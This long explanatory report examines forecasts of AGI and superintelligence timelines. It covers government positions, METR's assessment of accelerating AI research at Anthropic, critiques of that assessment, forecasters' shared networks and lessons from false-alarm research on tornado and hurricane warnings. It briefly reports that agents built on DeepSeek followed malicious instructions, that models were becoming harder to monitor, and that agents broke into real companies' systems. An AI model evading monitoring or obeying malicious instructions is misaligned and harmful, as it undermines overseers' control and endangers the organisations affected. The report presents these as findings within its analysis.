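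The new administration soon took a different view. In August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5 to some disappointment, the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved. Officials wanted to beat China in selling and using AI, and a long race suited that aim better than a short one.

In June 2025, under the new administration, the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to concentrate on demonstrable risks, such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. Demonstrable risks are nearly the opposite of forecast ones, because a tester can only demonstrate a danger that exists. That September, CAISI measured how far the Chinese company DeepSeek's models trailed American ones, and how much more readily agents built on DeepSeek's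 models followed malicious instructions. Both findings describe the present, so they help an official who thinks of AI as a race, whether it will end in 2027 or in 2040.

In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. The two positions are compatible, since someone can think superintelligence harmless and still want America to have it first. That same month AISI listed among its partners a Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which appears to be CAISI with a new name. In about a year, officials had gone from mocking "superintelligence" to using the word in the names of government bodies. Those names are not forecasts, and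 no one in the administration had publicly said when they expected superintelligence.

### Planning for several speeds

Some official bodies decline on principle to pick a date. In 2023 the UK Government Office for Science, which advises ministers, wrote five scenarios for 2030. In one, highly capable but unpredictable AI is freely available. In another, a few companies' narrower systems take people's jobs. A third has many moderately capable systems and widespread misuse. In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a lab's system seems generally intelligent and nobody can be sure it is safe. In "AI disappoints", AI improves only modestly and businesses are slow to adopt it.

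The International AI Safety Report 2026, which Bengio chaired and more than 30 countries backed, was published in February. It treats three paths to 2030 as plausible, in which progress slows or levels off, continues at its recent rate, or accelerates dramatically if AI begins to speed up AI research. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, published a similar exercise with four paths, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. In the fastest of these, AI broadly surpasses people's mental abilities by 2030, so the short-timeline forecast falls within the official range.

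A planner can use such a set of scenarios to look for measures that would help in all of them, like the ability to test models and a duty to report accidents. This is what the Commission's spokesperson meant by preparing for different scenarios. The method is weaker for measures that would help in only one scenario. A government deciding whether to spend heavily on emergency controls for 2028 needs to know how likely fast progress is, and without probabilities the minister has to guess.

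A body that lists every speed of AI progress also cannot show that it has changed its mind. Between February and November 2026, new evidence moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts by years. The same evidence makes the accelerating path more likely and the stalled one much less likely, but both were already on the list in February, so its readers would see no difference. The Office for Science could now at least rule out the modest abilities in its "AI disappoints" scenario, though slow adoption might still happen.

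### How far this group agrees

Officials agree more than they used to about how fast AI is progressing. The Commission found progress faster than older forecasts, AISI found it faster than it had expected, and the International AI Safety Report took seriously the idea that AI might speed up its own development. Officials' dates have converged very little. The firmest are von der Leyen's 2026 and Buchanan's "during Donald Trump's presidency", and the Commission did not stand by von der Leyen's. Her date also came from a lab, so treating it as a government's independent agreement with Amodei would count his forecast twice.

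Governments' silence on dates is only weak evidence that officials expect slow progress. Civil servants have good reasons to avoid giving a date that newspapers can check, and the scientists' letter would give any Commission official another. Intelligence agencies may have forecasts that they do not publish. What governments have published shows that they have committed little. AISI could redirect its testing in months, and a meeting with the labs costs almost nothing. If 2030 passed without AGI, governments would have less to undo than the funders, but they would also have much less in place if a Superhuman AI Researcher arrived in 2027.

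## How independent and how wide is the agreement?

Von der Leyen's date was easy to recognise as a copy because the Commission named its sources. Copying is harder to see among people who study AI progress for a living, because each adds their own reasoning. Ten forecasters who reach the same year from separate evidence give much better grounds for believing it than ten who have read the same document. In November 2026, several of the best-known forecasters read the same assessment of Anthropic by METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons.

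### What METR saw at Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR's evaluators in, according to Chan and Huamani's Associated Press story, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic showed them benchmark scores for unreleased models, measurements from training, figures on computing power, headcount and AI use, and its forecasts for a future model. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for data analysis.

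*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance. METR could therefore check whether Anthropic's records were consistent with each other, but it couldn't test the newest models itself. The records included the date each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, which let METR place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

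The public saw much less of the evidence than METR did. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, Anthropic could delete any non-public information, and METR could disclose that deletions had happened and whether its findings depended on the missing material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and said the deletions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the deletions made them harder to check.

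Readers have to decide how much to trust evidence they can't see. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR as implying that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published evidence. But METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

METR's record is a reason to trust its judgement. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier argument that its models posed very little risk of automating research. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a negative one. Mowshowitz adds that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, so wishful thinking is less likely to have misled them. But METR's judgement, though independent,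 rested entirely on data from Anthropic.

### How large the speed-up is

Most of METR's team judged that by October 2026, Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. The team wrote that it would not have been surprised if the multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

Most of the public evidence comes from a single index. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. On that version, Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other assumptions, for instance about how difficulty is spread across tasks, gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fitted the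 data about equally well.

The speed-up shrinks to 1.4 when METR adds models from other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of the measured speed-up is a correction. It also suggested that other companies may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does.

A reader, dprkay (2026), replotted the index in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a single jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a line 1.63 times as steep as before, also fit the points well. METR had argued against a jump alone. The difference matters for forecasting because a jump happens once, while a steeper slope keeps adding to the total.

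METR's claim about the cause of the acceleration is weaker than its claim about the speed. The team was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the acceleration. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, and thought other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to code and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

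### Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration"

A factor of two has a special status at Anthropic. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for handling dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for progress that AI has dramatically accelerated. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, sets out the version in force since July, which has two conditions:

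- Anthropic observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
- It is plausible that AI is causing this by automating research, and that growth in computing power or other inputs is not the reason.

In its IPO documents, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks METR's findings show that it already has.

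Anthropic had come close to saying so in the summer. In its public risk report in August, it said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, which it considered more likely too high than too low, though it also said a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

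The plausible range runs from 1.3 to 3, so an estimate of 1.97 can't settle whether the threshold of 2 has been reached. Anthropic has to make that judgement, and its incentives conflict, because rapid progress appeals to investors but also strengthens the case for limits on what it may build.

### From one assessment to many forecasts

Cotra published her post on 6 November, the day after METR's assessment. She works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted version, so her post contains reasoning about METR's evidence but no new observations. In her subtitle, she warned that if the acceleration compounds, "the naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year."

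She argues in four steps that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger gain in researchers' own speed.

1. Overall capability, measured as effective compute, is training compute multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If training compute grows at its usual rate, algorithms must make up the whole difference. They would have to improve about three times as fast if they normally provide half of the growth, and 2.5 times as fast if they normally provide two thirds. Cotra allows for error by using two to three.
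2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, progress in algorithms grows with the square root of labour, so researchers must be four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace then takes still more labour, and Cotra puts the uplift needed by October at around ten, with substantially more or less plausible.
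4. In informal polls on Slack, a workplace chat service, Anthropic's staff said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster. Cotra thinks the match with her ten is surprisingly good.

That match between the two numbers is not very impressive, because the polls were emoji votes that METR treated as very loose evidence.

On 9 November, Mowshowitz quoted Cotra's view that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. He placed events several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027* and wrote that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He changed his expectations only slightly because he had already revised them substantially. In support he cited Benjamin Todd's projection that Claude could be leading Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. Todd had extended Anthropic's figures on automation, so his projection is a second calculation about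 the same company.

On 10 November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) to 2027, citing METR's estimate as its main reason. By 19 November Defense One, a news site about the American military, had covered the subject. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) appeared under a headline announcing that experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive "as soon as next year".

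METR had estimated how fast one company was improving at one kind of task. Cotra and the AI Futures Project stated their uncertainty too, but a headline is too short to include it. The word "experts" also suggests several separate opinions, and readers would have had to follow the links to find out how many of that month's shorter timelines traced back to METR's 11-week estimate for Anthropic.

Counting the same evidence more than once can badly distort a belief. Suppose a reader gives a 20% chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2027, and thinks METR's result is three times as likely if this will happen as if it won't. The result should raise that chance to 43%. If the reader then treats the posts by Cotra, Mowshowitz and the AI Futures Project as three more independent results of the same strength, the chance rises to 95%.

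These later writers did add to METR's figure. Cotra showed what it implies about researchers, which gives critics a claim they can test, and the AI Futures Project compared it with several other ways of projecting progress. Some of the autumn's evidence did not depend on METR. Anyone with a proof checker can verify the theorems that AI proved, and AISI independently found that models were becoming harder to monitor. Neither result shows how fast a lab's research is speeding up, however, and METR's assessment is the main outside source on that question.

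### What critics dispute

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, published an explainer that largely agreed with METR, but he had changed his mind by 22 November. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he accepts that Anthropic has accelerated but disputes the cause and the implications.

#### Computing power for experiments

METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not growth in the computing power that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli considers such growth extremely likely. When AI lets a researcher test ten ideas in the time one used to take, a sensible company gives that researcher more chips.

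He measured the effect with a model by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × experimental compute^0.45.

Doubling Anthropic's usual experimental compute would make its overall progress about 1.24 times as fast, without any extra help from AI. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) then assumes that Anthropic increased its experimental compute in proportion to the uplift from AI. Under that assumption, the two exponents divide the credit 55 to 45, and AI's share of the acceleration falls from METR's 80% to about 44%.

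His argument depends on how much computing power Anthropic moved to experiments. Chips are expensive, and a company that gives more of them to researchers has fewer for training models and serving customers, so Anthropic may have raised the supply by much less. It began publishing figures on how it allocates its compute in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Publishing such figures regularly would help considerably in answering the question.

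It is also unclear what "due to AI" means. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic put more computing power into experiments because AI had made its researchers faster. Without AI, that computing power might have gone elsewhere, so one could credit AI with both the faster researchers and the extra experiments. Tadepalli's split between the two is more useful for predicting what comes next, because an AI that improves itself can compound its gains with little extra hardware, while every extra experiment needs chips. He also points out that if experimental compute drives much of the speed-up, governments could slow it by limiting that compute.

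#### Twelve times or 1.3 times

Tadepalli also questions the staff polls. He calculated what a company would give up to keep its AI if the AI made each researcher seven times as fast, well below the 12 times in the polls. In Greenblatt's model, such a company would rather lose 91% of its experimental compute, or dismiss 98% of its researchers, than go without AI. Tadepalli doubts that Anthropic's researchers would agree to either.

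OpenAI had asked its own researchers a question of this kind. The median respondent would have given up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its staff, to use the newest AI instead of GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that either answer implies an uplift of about 1.3. In the same model, that uplift would make overall progress only about 1.1 times as fast, though he expects the true effect to be somewhat larger.

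The two figures conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI's researchers compared the newest AI with GPT-5.2, already a capable coding assistant, while Anthropic's staff presumably compared their best model with working unaided. The 1.3 is therefore the extra gain from recent models, and the 12 is supposed to be the whole gain from AI. OpenAI's figure may still be more relevant to explaining an acceleration that began only in October 2025. It also comes from a better question, because people find it easier to exaggerate a multiple than to say they would give up colleagues.

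Other estimates fall between them. In a METR (2026) survey, the median estimates were that AI made people work three times as fast but raised the value of what they produced by a factor of 1.4 to 2. Anthropic said its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued from this that if each line was as good as before, standard economic models all implied an uplift above two. Some of his colleagues disagreed, and he noted that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other person had.

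In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt had used a strict definition, under which a fourfold uplift must be as useful as getting four hours of work for every hour, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. He considered that very unlikely at the time, and Mowshowitz reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Much of the gap between 12 and 1.3 could come from people using a looser definition than his.

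Cotra and Tadepalli disagree about the size of the uplift, but both assume that labour and experimental compute combine by a similar formula, and both had Greenblatt's help or used his model. If real research doesn't follow that formula, both could be wrong.

#### A late arrival at Anthropic

The blogger nostalgebraist offered a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that began in 2024. On Epoch's public index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which it trained by rewarding correct answers to hard problems. Anthropic's models did not show a similar increase in their rate of improvement until late 2025, perhaps because Anthropic adopted the same kind of training at scale a year after OpenAI.

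This would explain why the speed-up shrinks when METR includes other companies' models, and it fits METR's view that something other than help from AI played a large part in late 2025. It fits less well with METR's judgement that AI caused most of the speed-up by October 2026, but METR could not publish its reasons. Outsiders can't yet tell whether nostalgebraist has found the main cause or only how the acceleration began.

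Tadepalli found some support for his view in the progress of Google DeepMind, whose Gemini 4 models caught up with the leaders in the autumn. DeepMind's published results on research automation look more like OpenAI's than like METR's description of Anthropic. If better internal AI had become decisive, DeepMind should have fallen further behind. He concedes that a gap in unreleased models may remain. Google might also have caught up by spending more, in which case its progress would not show that AI uplift is small elsewhere.

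#### Faster research and expert-level AI

The objection that matters most for predicting a date concerns what happens after labs automate AI research. The AI Futures Project assumes that good enough AI research will lead to top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. Many people with long timelines disagree because they expect progress to wait for data from fields outside AI, which somebody has to collect in laboratories, hospitals or companies. Tadepalli finds such a delay plausible, though he says he has not thought about it enough to argue for it. He says METR's findings shouldn't change the mind of someone who doubts the step to TED-AI, because METR measured progress towards automating AI research. Hassabis gave a similar reason to expect delay at Davos when he said that a chemist's prediction still has to be tested.

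METR's capability update of 20 November raised doubts about the earlier step as well. The models designed evaluations that METR's staff found useless and scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America. Labs improve models partly by rewarding right answers, which works well in coding and mathematics but much less well for choosing a research direction, where the right answer may not be known for years. METR's doubled speed applies to well-specified tasks. Like a long time horizon, it is therefore better evidence about an Automated Coder than about a SAR.

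### The links between the groups

METR has ties to most of the other organisations. Its website lists past work with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, a partnership with AISI, technical help for the European AI Office and membership of the consortium around the American institute. A lab, an evaluator and a government can therefore hold similar views because they use the same measurements.

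Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's time horizons under the heading "Evidence from the outside world". The AI Futures Project bases its dates on the same scale, and AISI measures hacking in a similar way. If the scale misleads, as Nguyen and Fithian found it partly does for short tasks, all of these groups could make the same mistake and treat one another's results as confirmation.

In the last few weeks, OpenAI published its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before later training. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's curve. Outsiders can now use this measure, which doesn't depend on METR or Epoch, to see how quickly each lab's models have improved. But it doesn't capture gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve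 scientific problems, so it would miss much of what METR believes has accelerated.

People also move between the groups. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before she founded METR. Paul Christiano left OpenAI, set up the research centre that METR grew out of, and later led safety work at the American institute. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and AISI before he led Resolution, which Coefficient Giving funds. Cotra wrote her 2020 forecast at Open Philanthropy and said in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that she had joined METR. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, went to Anthropic.

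| Link | What is on record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Lab leaders as sources | The Commission named Amodei, Altman and Huang. The AI Futures Project gave a little weight to lab researchers' predictions | How far the dates would differ without them |
| Common measures | The AI Futures Project and Anthropic both use METR's time horizons. METR's main public evidence on Anthropic is a version of Epoch's index | Whether errors in the measures are large |
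| Funders | Coefficient Giving pays Epoch and Redwood Research. Tallinn's fund pays the AI Futures Project, and he invested early in Anthropic | Whether grantees' dates affect their grants |
| METR's income | Donors fund it. Labs give it access and free tokens | Whether a wish to keep that access softens its criticism |
| Early readers | Cotra thanked Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for help or comments | What their comments changed |
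| Careers | Barnes, Christiano, Irving, Cotra, Karnofsky and Kokotajlo have each worked at more than one of these organisations | Whether shared careers spread beliefs or just expertise |

The records show who paid, employed or advised whom, but not that anybody asked for an early date. People in this network also often contradict one another in public. METR criticised Anthropic's evidence, Kwa's colleagues rejected his conclusion, and Lifland's median was years later than Kokotajlo's for most of 2026. An organised campaign would probably look more uniform. It is more likely that these people overlook the same things because they read the same posts and rely on the same benchmarks.

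The network did not lead its members to overestimate AI progress, at least in 2026. In January Cotra predicted that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of about 40 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, and she called her forecast much too conservative. If these forecasters had been encouraging one another towards ever earlier dates, their recent forecasts of progress should have been too high.

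### Who stands outside

People outside this network give much later dates. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys computer scientists, economists, industry staff, policy specialists and skilled forecasters for its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In April and May 2026, the panel's median date for AGI, strictly defined, was 2050. A few months earlier, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2030 and Lifland's was 2035.

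Part of that gap of 15 to 20 years comes from definitions, since stricter ones give later dates, and part probably comes from who the forecasters are. Researchers who join a group that forecasts AGI already tend to think the question urgent, whereas a panel that recruits economists and computer scientists for their general expertise includes many who don't. LEAP is therefore a better sample of informed opinion, but not necessarily a more accurate one, because many of its members may have thought about the question only briefly.

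Surveys of AI researchers also give late dates, and most are older. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, compared with 2060 a year earlier, and they gave a 10% chance of it by 2027. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published in March 2025, 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

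Researchers as a group have recently underestimated the pace of AI progress. AI solved a famous open problem in mathematics 28 years before the median date forecast in the December 2024 survey. This is a reason not to simply average LEAP's 2050 with Kokotajlo's 2027. The panel's independence is valuable, but the forecasters in the network have been more accurate over the past two years, and neither group has a track record on AGI itself.

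#### AI as a normal technology

The best-developed alternative comes from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Sayash Kapoor. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* appeared in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. By "normal" they mean that people will remain in control of AI and that its largest effects will take decades. They still consider it important, and compare it to electricity and the internet.

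Narayanan and Kapoor separate several stages that forecasts often merge. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, individuals start using them, and organisations change how they work. The last stage is usually the slowest. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine, they expect safety rules to slow adoption further. They also doubt that intelligence is a single quantity that machines can keep gaining, and they prefer to ask how much power people give to AI systems.

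METR's result is mainly evidence about the invention stage. Someone could accept that Anthropic is inventing twice as fast and still expect hospitals and law firms to change slowly, so the autumn's events leave the essay's account of adoption largely intact. Its doubts about superintelligence are more open to challenge. If AI automated AI research and the result soon outperformed experts in most fields, the technology would not be normal, even if the economy took a long time to change.

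In November 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor joined Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen in writing *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They agreed that AI as strong as *AI 2027* describes would not be a normal technology if it came this decade, and that AI would be a normal technology until such AI arrived. The two sides therefore disagree largely about whether such AI is near. Evidence could help answer that question, but they still differ about what evidence would be needed.

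#### Whose views have changed

LEAP's 2050 forecast, the researcher surveys and *AI as Normal Technology* all predate the Millennium Prize result in September, Amodei's call to slow down and METR's assessment. They show what people believed before the strongest evidence for short timelines arrived, so they shouldn't be cited as responses to it.

Those who have changed their views since have mostly moved towards earlier dates, though not always permanently. Cotra called METR's assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. Tadepalli first accepted its main conclusions, then withdrew part of his support, complaining that people had been "updating too quickly". Mowshowitz barely changed his view. When METR released its November update, Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he was not surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks. He welcomed the more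 creative tests and said much more work was needed. His comments suggest that his view has not changed much, and those results gave him little reason to change it.

LEAP's next answers on AGI will be unusually informative because most of its members are outside the network around METR. LEAP also questions them repeatedly, so it can show how far the autumn's evidence moves them. If their median stayed near 2050, the AI Futures Project would have to explain why so many informed people found METR's result unconvincing. If it fell by a decade or more, the early dates would have gained support from people who had no part in producing them, though METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic would still be among the main reasons.

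## What would a missed date cost in credibility and in policy?

When a forecaster's date passes without the predicted event, some people stop listening, including a few lawmakers. Events in 2025 and 2026 give only a partial measure of the damage, because the best-known dates, in 2027 and 2028, had not yet arrived. After OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, many forecasters moved their dates a year or two later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier again.

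### The slump after GPT-5

Altman had set very high expectations, saying GPT-5 felt like a PhD-level expert in every topic, according to Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, which previews a report for MIT Technology Review. In the first week, users faced tight usage limits, a colder personality and a faulty router, the component that chooses which model answers a question. They complained so much that OpenAI brought back the older GPT-4o, as Roytburg (2025) reported in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

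Two days after the release, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, wrote that "Doomer narratives were wrong," using a mocking name for people who fear that AI could escape human control or kill everyone. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) reported the post the next day, and the economist Tyler Cowen reprinted it in full, with approval, in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). Sacks argued that doomers had predicted a rapid take-off, in which one lab's model improves itself and leaves the others behind. He said that instead, five American companies kept overtaking one another, their models scored about the same on benchmarks, and people still had to set the goals and check the output. He acknowledged that this could change.

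His observations were fair, but they couldn't refute a forecast that placed the take-off in 2027. The race would also have looked close in August 2025 under the *AI 2027* scenario, because AI doesn't take over the research there until two years later.

The following week, Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* pointed out that GPT-5 was exactly on METR's time-horizon trend. GPT-5 was not much bigger than its predecessors, so nobody should have expected a leap. The newsletter's author blamed the disappointment on the name, because OpenAI had taught the public to expect a far larger model with each new number. He expected policymakers to conclude that AI was slowing down and that preparing for transformative AI was less urgent. Warnings about AI thus lost credibility because a product disappointed, before any of the main forecasts had failed.

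Press coverage was mixed. Two weeks after the launch, Wong (2025) wrote in The Atlantic's *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* that the warnings were becoming "harder to dismiss". By December, journalists were more sceptical, and MIT Technology Review's *Hype Correction* collected stories about inflated expectations. Scepticism did not guarantee accuracy either. A writer for The Argument, looking back at predictions about AI in 2025, was struck by how badly those made "from vibes" had done.

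For the MIT Technology Review report, a journalist interviewed 20 people who study or campaign for AI safety. Most said their timelines to dangerous systems had lengthened slightly over the year. "Thank God we have more time," said the researcher Jeffrey Ladish. Kokotajlo thought AI policy was getting worse and called the posts by Sacks and his colleague Sriram Krishnan "deranged and/or dishonest". The title *AI 2027* made it easy for critics to mock people in AI safety for thinking AGI was imminent, which they routinely did.

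Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, answered that the case for worry "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner said that even if AGI were possible only within 30 years, many people should be working on it. These arguments defend research that will matter whenever such systems arrive, and defend it well, but they help less if someone used an early date to persuade a government to hurry.

In January 2026 newspapers reported the AI Futures Project's later dates, the Guardian under the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". On 27 January the group published a list of errors in the coverage. Several papers had confused most likely years with medians and implied that the group was once confident of 2027. Some had also presented the default forecast on its website as Kokotajlo's, though it used Lifland's estimates. The group changed the default,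 but it had also encouraged the impression that it was confident of 2027 by choosing the title "AI 2027".

Its record of Kokotajlo's past forecasts shows that the delay was small compared with his earlier revisions. His median for AGI was about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020, 2030 by November 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. The delay that made headlines moved his forecast from 2028 back to 2030, where it had been five years earlier.

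### What recovered in 2026

Forecasters changed direction quickly. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier, under the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" By November the press was again running headlines about superintelligence within a year.

Americans had been uneasy about AI throughout. In June 2025, two months before GPT-5, the Pew Research Center found that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and 10% were more excited than concerned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, 2026) reported in October that 64% held that view, including majorities of both parties, while 8% thought AI was developing too slowly. In a Quinnipiac poll that September, 73% were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Because these polls asked different questions, they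 can't show whether opinion dipped after GPT-5. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America.

Most of the American unease about AI has little to do with dates. The law firm WilmerHale reported in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) that candidates campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that voters blame on data centres. Voters angry about their electricity bills will still be angry if AGI doesn't arrive by 2030. Forecasters who miss a date would probably lose more support among officials and journalists than among voters.

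Laws followed the mood about AI less closely than headlines did. The Trump administration already wanted light rules before GPT-5, and the slump gave officials a new argument for them. After Congress refused to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, Trump tried to impose the same bar by executive order in December 2025, according to Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*. California's governor signed SB 53, the first major American law on AI safety, less than two months after GPT-5 came out. Illinois enacted a stricter law in July 2026, months before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

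Trump has only partly softened his position. In early November 2026, less than two months after his "hoax" remark about AI's dangers, he said he didn't mind guardrails as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. Two weeks later, Bloomberg reported that he had told foreign leaders his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". Congress has moved further toward regulation. After Democrats won both houses that month, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though Trump would still have to sign it.

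The people who had warned about AI regained their audience because AI progress sped up. Agents broke into real companies' systems, AI proved famous theorems, and METR reported from inside Anthropic. If forecasts for 2028 fail because progress has slowed, the people who gave the warnings will have no such evidence to win their audience back. The 2025 slump therefore probably understates the damage a real miss would do.

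### What people do after a false alarm

Emergency managers have long worried that people stop responding to warnings after too many false ones, which they call the cry-wolf effect. The most data comes from tornado warnings. The US National Weather Service issues each warning for a particular area and period, and counts it as a false alarm if no tornado touches down there during that period. About three in four are false alarms.

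In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter (2009) used regional differences in the false-alarm ratio to model deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Holding other factors constant, a one-standard-deviation increase in an area's ratio raised expected deaths by 12–29% and injuries by 14–32%. Forecasters have since become more reluctant to issue warnings, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice*, and Simmons told the paper that cutting false alarms had merit. But his and Sutter's estimates suggest that it would not save lives overall if it also shortened notice, because the harm from shorter notice would roughly cancel the benefit of fewer false alarms.

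For *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked people what they did when they heard a warning, which casualty figures don't show. They interviewed 804 people by telephone, each within about a month of one of 17 storms or warnings. Each ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio was associated with about 18% lower odds that a resident had taken any protective action.

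Oddly, the residents seemed unaware of how common the false alarms were. Nearly two thirds rated their frequency at one or two out of ten, though most areas had a false alarm ratio above 50%. People's beliefs about the ratio did not predict what they did. Perhaps counties with many false alarms differ in some other way that also makes people less careful. The response rate was only 11%, and Trainor and colleagues urge caution.

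*Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) found no sign that false alarms make people ignore later tornado warnings, based on four surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States. The share of a county's warnings that were false alarms did not predict whether residents took shelter, and those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to shelter.

Hurricane research is more reassuring about behaviour than about trust. In 1996 the governor of South Carolina ordered the coast to evacuate for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran, but both storms came ashore in North Carolina. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter's team interviewed residents outside shops less than two weeks after Fran. *Crying Wolf* (Dow, 1998) reported that 42% had left for Bertha and 60% for Fran, the stronger storm. About three quarters made the same choice both times, and only a few of those who said they would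 stay next time blamed the false alarms. *South Carolina's Response to Hurricane Floyd* (Dow and Cutter, 2000) recorded an evacuation of unprecedented size when Floyd approached three years later.

Officials nevertheless did poorly in the 1996 survey. Residents rated the Weather Channel more reliable than the governor's office, and among those who said their next evacuation decision would "depend" on something, almost none named official orders. They still evacuated for hurricanes, but decided for themselves when to leave. Dow saw a significant loss of official credibility, although she had no earlier survey of the same people for comparison.

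The tornado and hurricane findings may differ because people have minutes to respond to a tornado warning, so they must either trust the siren or ignore it. A hurricane takes days to arrive, so people have time to check its track on television.

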